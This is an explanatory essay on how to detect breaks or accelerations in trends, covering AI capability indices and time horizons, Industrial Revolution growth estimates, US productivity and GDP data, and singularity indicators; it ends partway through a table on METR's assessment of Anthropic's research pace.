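Researchers who track AI hope to be in this better position, because companies release dozens of models a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration. They used their own method of combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

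Ho and colleagues ran the test on artificial data in which they knew when progress sped up. In a typical setting, they simulated 600 models over ten years, scored each on a quarter of the available benchmarks, and doubled the pace of progress at the start of 2027. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the simulated scores and fitted two lines to the frontier models, without fixing the breakpoint in advance. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line's slope exceeded the first's by a chosen ratio, which happened about three months after the pace doubled.

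This speed is less surprising given how small the noise is compared with the trend. Ho and colleagues based the simulated trend on actual progress of about 0.55 units a year, and the noise in their example has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress. After three months at double the pace, the frontier is 0.14 units above its old trend line, nearly three times the standard deviation of the noise in a single model.

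Raising the noise from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and a fourfold speed-up was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

The main weakness of Ho and colleagues' rule is false alarms. In their simulations of steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If there were a 10% chance that the pace had really doubled, and the rule caught every real case, an alarm would be correct only about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues call the rule ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. The F test was designed to account for uncertainty in the slopes, which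 a threshold on their ratio ignores. Ho and colleagues also assumed independent, normally distributed noise. Models from the same company often share methods and data, so their errors are probably correlated, and detection would take longer.

### A break in research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied a search over dates, with a bootstrap, to real AI models. It measured how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, which is one part of research skill. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test chose the experiments, and a separate, fixed AI system coded and ran them. Human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt at each task served as the baseline.

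The runs produced two measures. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score, so a model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the 17 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. They tested for a break at every release that left at least three models on each side, and compared the largest F statistic with those from 3,000 artificial series that had no break. They then repeated the search with ECI in place of the date. A break against ECI means that this skill began to rise faster relative to general capability, while a break against the date could mean only that AI was improving faster in general.

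| Measure | Plotted against | Largest F | p-value | Doubling before the break | Doubling after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier | ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Performance multiplier | date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months (one trend) | 14.6 months (one trend) |

The compute multiplier has a significant break on both scales, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The change of pace is more certain than its date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on that release in only 48% of samples, and mostly on nearby releases in the others. Allowing for the uncertain date, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. The break remained significant in 82% of samples after they dropped the newest two models, so the latest models alone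 don't explain it.

It is less clear that the change was abrupt. The artificial series all follow a single straight line, so the low p-values are evidence against a straight line but not against a smooth curve. The actual multipliers were above the single line at both ends and below it in the middle, which either a kink or a steady acceleration would produce. Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, so there is little data on the earlier pace. Future models could help settle this, because a smooth acceleration should bring the doubling time well below three months, while a single abrupt change should leave it at about three months.

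If Jaffe and Sherburn had named December 2025 in advance as the date of a break in the performance multiplier, an ordinary Chow test would have given a p-value of about 0.008 (F = 7.2, 17 models). They searched over dates instead, and allowing for the search raises the p-value to 0.12, so they kept a single trend. This is compatible with the result for the compute multiplier, because a model can reach the expert's score much sooner without finishing far ahead. Opus 5.5, for example, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 but a performance multiplier of only 1.14. With so few models, the test could easily miss a moderate change of slope, so the lack of a significant break is only weak evidence that final scores kept to their old trend.

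## Looking for a break in economic data

Economic data cover far more years than data on AI models, but historians had to reconstruct the oldest figures, and government agencies keep revising the newest. Even the Industrial Revolution, the standard example of a break in growth, looks different depending on the reconstruction.

### British growth, revised downwards

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British growth rose sharply after 1780. C. Knick Harley and N. F. R. Crafts published lower estimates in the 1980s. The table compares Deane and Cole's yearly growth rates with those Crafts published in 1985.

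| Period | Output, Deane and Cole | Output, Crafts | Output per head, Deane and Cole | Output per head, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Part of the dispute was about cotton, which grew much faster than most other industries. Harley argued that earlier indices of industrial output gave cotton too much weight. If cotton output grows by 7% a year and the rest of industry by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 1.6% when cotton makes up a tenth of it, and by 2.5% when cotton makes up a quarter.

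In Deane and Cole's figures, output growth triples around 1780, which is a clear break in the growth rate. In Crafts's figures, it rises in even steps, as a smooth acceleration would if averaged over successive periods. Growth in output per head changes less, since about 60% of the rise in Crafts's output growth between 1760–1780 and 1801–1831 came from faster population growth. Neither set of figures shows a jump in the level of output, although averages over twenty or thirty years would hide a small one.

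The revision moved growth to an earlier date without removing it. Output per head doubled between 1780 and 1831 on the older rates, but rose by only 26% on Crafts's. If both accounts end at the same level in 1831, Britain in 1780 must have been about 60% richer than Deane and Cole thought. Substantial growth must therefore have happened before then, as Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) point out in *When Did Growth Begin?*

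### When English productivity began to grow

Bouscasse and colleagues use data on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period, to look for this earlier growth. Real wages rose as plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were back almost exactly to their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not changed, since better methods would have allowed the same number of people to earn more. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

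Their simplest model turns this observation into an equation:

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

The 0.70 figure comes from the change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. A 10% larger population lowers the wage by about 6%, and the model attributes wage changes that population doesn't explain to productivity. A fuller model adds capital and allows land to become less important after 1760. The table shows average productivity growth per decade in three sets of results.

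| Estimate | Before 1600 | After 1600 | Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0% | 4%, 1600–1810 | 19%, from 1810 |
| Fuller model, 2023 draft | 0% | 3%, 1600–1760 | 6%, from 1770 |
| Fuller model, final version | 0% | 2%, 1600–1800 | 5%, 1810–1860 |

The date of the first break stayed the same through the revisions, but the second moved by forty years between the draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), and the journal version, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025). The simple model also has a far larger break in 1810 than the final model. Steam power made energy without using much land, so a growing population ran into diminishing returns less quickly than before. This appears as higher productivity in the simple model, but as a change in the role of land in the final one. Much the same data on wages and population can therefore fit either a very large break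 or a smaller one combined with a change in the role of land. The second reading is more convincing because it also explains why rents rose only modestly after 1760, when labour and capital were growing so fast.

The evidence for a sharp break in 1600 is weaker. The simple model assumes steady average growth between breaks, places one break in 1810, and searches for another between 1550 and 1800, so it can find abrupt changes in growth but not a smooth acceleration. Within the model's second phase, growth rose slightly, from 3.2% a decade up to 1640 to 4.2% up to 1680 and 4.5% after that. There is only a 60% chance that the first break came before 1640, and a 27% chance that it came after 1680. The range for growth before 1600 is −1% to 2% a decade, which includes the 0.4% implied by Kremer's population figures, so very slow growth in the Middle Ages remains possible.

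Bouscasse and colleagues cite a separate study that supports a change around 1600, when the share of workers in agriculture began a long fall. But they also cite estimates by Stephen Broadberry and others in which income per head grew slowly but steadily from 1270, which would make 1600 much less special.

### Why "revolution" remains in dispute

Historians can agree that cotton output soared and income per head rose slowly, yet disagree about whether there was a revolution. Some require living standards to start rising much faster, and the lower growth estimates are good evidence against that, since Crafts's figures show little sign of it before 1831. Those estimates have almost no bearing on whether there was a change of regime, which other historians require, because the declining importance of land shows such a change whether income per head grew by 0.5% or 1.6%.

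Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how rich Britain was in 1780 and who gained from its growth. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose. Friedrich Engels thought the owners of capital had taken the gains, and historians call the episode Engels' Pause. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute it instead to rapid population growth, which held wages down as long as land was scarce. If they are right, wages can stagnate during an economic transformation even when machines are not reducing labour's share of income.

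### The American shifts of 1973 and 1995

Later shifts were still not easy to recognise, even with much better statistics. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and at about half that rate until 1995. It then grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before slowing again, as Frey (2026) recounts in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*.

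In 1974 the slowdown looked like the effect of an oil shock and a recession. Productivity fell that year and grew strongly in the next two, as it usually does in a recovery, so economists had good reason to think the old trend had resumed. The weak growth of the late 1970s made that harder to believe, and in 1979 the economist Edward Denison published a book trying to explain the slowdown. It takes about five years to distinguish a fall of 1.4 points from ordinary yearly variation of 1.5 points, so the delay was about as long as one would expect.

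The speed-up of 1995 took about as long to recognise. In 1987 Robert Solow had remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected from profits and business reports, as well as the published series, that the official figures understated productivity growth. In October 1999 government statisticians began to count software as investment, which raised measured output growth and made the acceleration clearer. Revisions in 2001 had the opposite effect, lowering estimated productivity growth for 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0% and removing much of what had looked like a further acceleration.

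The surge faded in the mid-2000s, but the financial crisis obscured its end. Companies cut jobs faster than output, so productivity rose quickly in 2009 and 2010. Economists such as John Fernald later showed that the slowdown had begun before the recession. Productivity growth averaged 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, close to its rate before 1995.

In hindsight, the speed-up of 1995 looks more like a gradual rise in the level of output per hour than a lasting change in its growth rate. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves output per hour about 16% above its old trend, and the gap then stops widening. An observer in 2000 could have correctly concluded that growth had risen but mistakenly expected the new rate to last.

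### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" for a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He proposes looking beyond the growth rate and asking whether the economy already shows the trends that his growth model predicts as it approaches that boundary.

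| What the model predicts | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour | If it cannot, scarce labour will hold back growth however cheap computing becomes |
| Productivity growth rises | The fastest-improving inputs account for a growing part of production |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income |
| Capital grows faster than output | Cheap and productive machines accumulate |
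| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Computers and software improve faster than other equipment |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Standard statistics miss many gains from new digital products |

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10% more effective each year. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25, so capital can replace labour fairly easily. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The yearly improvement adds about 3% to output when capital receives 30% of income and about 9% when it receives 90%.

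This acceleration would be very slow at first. At an elasticity of 1.25, a 10% rise in effective capital per worker increases capital's income by only about 2% relative to labour's. If capital's share of income starts at 30%, it reaches 39% after twenty years and 90% after about 160, although extra investment would speed this up. Economists would therefore have decades to notice the trend, but the change in any one year would be small.

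Nordhaus found that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Capital's share and the share of information capital were rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was close. The online summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* concludes from his results that a singularity will not come before 2100.

That date holds only if the transition is as gradual as in his model. In Hansen and Prescott's account of industrialisation, wages and rents show no sign of the change until factories become profitable, so tests like Nordhaus's would have come out negative until then. His results are good evidence against a singularity that was already under way, but much weaker evidence about whether AI might later cross a threshold.

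### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

*The Transformation Tracker*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, applies a modified version of Nordhaus's approach every month. It looks for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops the substitutability test because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and the unmeasured productivity test because no regular series exists, though the lab plans to add one. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It might rise at first, if capital accumulates before it raises output much, and fall later, if each machine produces much more.

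With several additions, the tracker has twelve indicators. The table gives its readings of 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Why AI-driven growth might raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labour no longer limits production | neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The same inputs produce more | neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Capital replaces hours of work | neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be richer save less | mild |
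| Capital's share of income | Machines replace workers | strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics | Machines increasingly make other machines | neutral |
| Highest capital share for any industry's products | Some industry may come close to needing no labour | neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Growth depends on computing | mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Software becomes more important | mild |
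| Software and research as a share of business assets | Intellectual property becomes more important | strong |
| Growth in energy use | More machines need more energy | neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Computing needs electricity | mild |

The two capital shares for products cover the whole supply chain behind each dollar of spending. If a computer company buys chips, for instance, the calculation includes the wages and profits of the chip maker and its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that capital could reproduce itself without any labour.

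To decide how unusual a reading is, the paper fits a straight trend to each indicator, typically from 1997 to 2019. The model allows deviations to persist, so a high quarter tends to follow another high quarter. For shares, the paper first takes the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder, which removes the limits at 0 and 100%. It then generates an artificial history from the model, refits the model to that history, and simulates the years after 2019. Repeating this many times gives a range that reflects both ordinary variation and uncertainty about the trend. The paper compares one-year averages of the actual data with the same averages in the simulations. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

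After 2019, the simulations vary around the level that the old trend had reached in 2010 instead of continuing the trend. Suppose an indicator has been rising by 2 units a year and usually strays about 5 units from its trend. By 2026 it is 32 units above its 2010 level, so it scores as strong evidence even though it is still exactly on its old trend. Conversely, an indicator that falls by 2 units a year until 2019 and then rises by 2 units a year has an obvious kink, but it would score as neutral because in 2026 it is only 4 units below its 2010 level.

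This rule is deliberate. The tracker counts an indicator that had been falling in favour of transformation only once it has recovered to a higher level, and it treats the persistence of a rising trend as evidence in itself. That makes sense if a transformation would be the culmination of an old trend, as it is in Nordhaus's model. But "strong evidence" on the tracker does not mean that a trend has broken. The tracker describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

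The number of positive readings is also hard to interpret. If the indicators were independent and had only varied around their 2010 levels, each would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or strong, and six or more of the twelve would do so about 2% of the time. But several indicators overlap, and some were already rising before 2019. The authors conclude that there was no decisive evidence of transformation in July 2026.

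### Interest rates as an early signal

Most of these series can change only after AI has affected production. Interest rates could change sooner, because lenders and borrowers act on their expectations. In a standard model of saving, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth raises the real interest rate by about one point. If investors were confident of 30% growth within a few years, long-term rates should already be extremely high.

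The ten-year rate on US government debt rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says most observers attribute most of the rise to AI spending. Baker is not sure, and mentions that investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. A rise of this size is therefore weak evidence about expected growth, and even a large one would only show that investors expected a break, and they could be wrong.

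### Output per hour in late 2026

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the fastest rate since 2020, but one quarter is poor evidence of a shift to faster growth. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 3 points at an annual rate, 4.9% is less than one standard deviation above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Over the full year, output per hour rose by 2.4%.

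Whether recent productivity growth looks like a break depends on which earlier period is used as the trend. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the average since 1947. With yearly variation of 1.5 percentage points, it would take about fourteen years, until around 2034, to distinguish a rise of 0.8 points from the earlier average, assuming that average is known precisely.

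Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put third-quarter growth at 3.6%. Early in 2026 it also raised its figure for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%. The bureau must have lowered that figure since, because otherwise 4.9% would not be the highest rate since 2020.

Even if the improvement since 2019 is a real gear shift, AI is probably not its main cause. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most of the improvement came before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports the economist Jason Furman's estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which is less than a tenth of a point a year. In Furman's preferred forecast, productivity growth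 rises from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would be a gear shift but far from explosive growth.

In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov says that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. If so, workers have been producing more because they have more equipment, which raises growth only temporarily in a Solow model. A break could still be under way in part of the economy without showing in the national figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared.

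### How the AI investment boom affects GDP growth

U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The first estimate was 3.4%. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026), so the quarter was good but not unusual. Growth reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, then dropped to 0.2% by the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

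Annualizing quarterly growth makes a small jump in output look like a large change in growth. A one-off rise of 0.3% in the level of output adds about 1.2 points to that quarter's annualized rate, the full difference between 3.1% and 4.3%. If that rise was the only change, growth should fall back in the next quarter. An early estimate for the fourth quarter was 2.9%, according to Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*.

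The boom in AI investment adds less to GDP than its size suggests. GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If an American company buys a billion dollars' worth of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by a billion, and GDP does not change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as AI-related investment added.

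Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the data-centre build-out has raised GDP. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of this went on imports. He finds that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3% since mid-2024, or a little over a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. The total is about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. He stresses that this is only one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains.

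Sales to private domestic buyers, another widely reported figure, grew at a rate of 5.8%. Some economists use it to judge the economy's underlying strength because it leaves out volatile items. But it adds consumer spending to private investment without subtracting imports, so it counts foreign-made chips in full. During an investment boom like this, it can greatly exaggerate how fast American production is growing.

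Even domestic construction boosts growth only temporarily unless spending keeps rising. In Furman's simulation, if data-centre spending stays at 1.6% of GDP from the end of 2026, GDP is about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom, and the effect levels off. If the boom ended and share prices lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Demand from the build-out therefore causes a small, reversible rise in the level of GDP. The build-out would cause a lasting rise in the growth rate only if the finished data centres kept raising productivity growth.

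A very large acceleration in growth, to 30% for example, would be unmistakable in GDP data within a quarter or two. But the data would not show that a powerful AI system existed if its developers had not yet put it to commercial use.

### What labour's share can reveal

A change of regime could show up in labour's share of income before it affected growth. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour had risen by 2.4% and real hourly pay by only 0.7%. A broader measure, the pay and benefits of all employees, fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers'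 share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of this income.

A series that has been falling for years can set a record low without departing from its trend. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that labour's share of US national income had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and had been falling since 2001. The share has fallen by 0.5% to 0.8% of its own value each year since 2001, and at that pace it would take about a century to halve.

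A much faster fall in labour's share, sustained for several years, would be a clear break in the series, but its cause might be greater market power among large firms instead of new technology. To connect the fall to AI, economists would need to compare industries and occupations and see whether the share fell first and furthest where AI had taken over the most work. Even a stable share does not rule out a change of regime, as Aghion and colleagues' simulation of near-complete automation shows.

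## Looking for a break in AI capability data

AI affects economic statistics only after companies have put it to work, so forecasters also look for breaks in measurements of the AI systems themselves, where a change should show up earlier. But these series cover only a few years, the timing of their data points depends on when companies release models, and researchers had to invent the scales.

### How ECI and the time horizon work

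Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which stops being informative as models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this makes it possible to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

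The formula shows why a single benchmark can make steady progress look sudden. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 120 scores 2%, and models at 130, 140, 150 and 160 score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If capability on the index rose by a steady 10 points a year, scores would start near zero and then climb from 12% to 88% in two years.

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the formula as

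chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the expert's time, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When β is 1, the odds of success are simply h to t. A model with a horizon of one hour then has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

Time horizons grow by percentages, so analysts usually plot their logarithm. ECI has an arbitrary zero point, which makes percentage changes meaningless, so analysts measure its progress in points a year. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

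### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

An early dispute about sudden progress in language models was about how researchers scored the models' answers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, GPT-3's score on arithmetic problems stayed near zero as the model grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

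Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-digit answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right, on average | Chance of a fully correct answer |
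|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

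Later work showed that scoring only partly explains these jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Some abilities therefore seem to have a threshold. But these graphs plot ability against a model's size or prediction error, not against time. If companies build larger models at a steady pace, an abrupt rise on such a graph need not mean a surprising jump over time.

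A smooth improvement in skill can also produce an abrupt change in usefulness, because many tasks are all or nothing. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is no more useful than one with five wrong digits.

The same arithmetic applies to the time horizon. If a task fails whenever any step fails, a model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. At 98.5% the figure is 46 steps, at 99% it is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. If the error rate fell by half a percentage point a year, the time horizon would therefore follow a hyperbola, with a singularity in the year the error rate reached zero. Acceleration in the horizon does not by itself show that research has sped up.

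### The break of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record ECI scores, choosing the breakpoint that gave the best fit. In this fit, the scores rise by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, an acceleration of about 90%. Time horizons show a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, as METR originally estimated, a 40% acceleration would shorten the doubling time to five months.

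The online post *METR Time Horizons* finds a larger change after METR revised its tasks in 2026. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. The post argues that the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. A company could expand this training much faster than its total computing budget while the training used little of that budget, but not once it takes a large share. If this explanation is right, the speed-up of 2024 was a level effect like the one in the Solow model, spread over two or three years.

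Two lines would also fit a smooth acceleration better than one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a single line, a line with a break, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. Another is a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

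Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it forecast the next six months from successive starting dates. The comparison covers four metrics.

| Metric | Did progress accelerate? | Best single explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
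| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning problems | no | one straight line |

The entry for the three accelerating metrics is the curve that predicted best across all three. On any single metric, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the comparison is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about the shape of the change.

WeirdML may be an informative exception because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, conditions for which companies had not been training their models. But the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

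### One kink, or a new technology overtaking an old one

In September 2026 Epoch AI again fitted separate lines, this time with newer data. One line covered the ten non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and the other covered the thirteen reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
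| Progress, ECI points a year | 6 | 14 |
| Height of the line, 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| Height of the line, 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 |

On this reading, the overall record sped up because a faster-improving technology overtook a slower one, though neither technology itself sped up. Industry overtakes farming in much the same way in Hanson's sum of exponentials. The change combines a jump with a gear shift. The jump is the 4.7-point gap between the lines in September 2024, which equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

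The jump was also hard to recognise when it happened. The first reasoning model in the series, o1-mini, scored 136.6, still inside the 90% range that Epoch AI draws around the older line. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, clearly outside that range.

The line for models without reasoning depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year later, the record had risen by only 0.3 points. A line fitted to just the nine later models rises by about 11 points a year instead of 6. Most of the difference in slope between models with and without reasoning therefore comes from GPT-4's unusually high score for its date. Progress in models without reasoning also seems to have sped up in early 2024, which fits Epoch AI's April breakpoint better than the release of o1 in September.

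Progress seems to have been slower before 2024 even if we set aside GPT-4, whose high score could make the gains that followed look small. In the version of the index that Epoch AI used for its earlier fit, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost two years later, a gain of about 4 points a year. Reasoning probably explains only part of the speedup. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean.

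Nobody can now check whether the older technology would have kept its pace, because Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The composition of AI revenue has shifted in a similar way. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been growing tenfold. Total growth accelerated because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

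Ge and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the idea of two technologies. In their model,

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time. As one curve flattens, the other is still steep, so their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until both have passed their midpoints. The estimates put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. After that, on this account, exponential growth needs another breakthrough.

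Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-curve to METR's horizons. Its midpoint was in June 2025, and they concluded that a plateau might be near. The S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential by their measure, the squared error in the horizon itself. This measure gives most of the weight to the latest models, since a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on one of five minutes. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make their own forecast.

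Progress has shown no sign of a plateau since their paper appeared in February 2026. The record ECI score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. The idea that two improving technologies multiply each other remains plausible, but the midpoint of an S-curve is very hard to locate before a series has visibly slowed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second possible break concerns Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use. Anthropic's version of ECI, called AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

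METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimate | New pace, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
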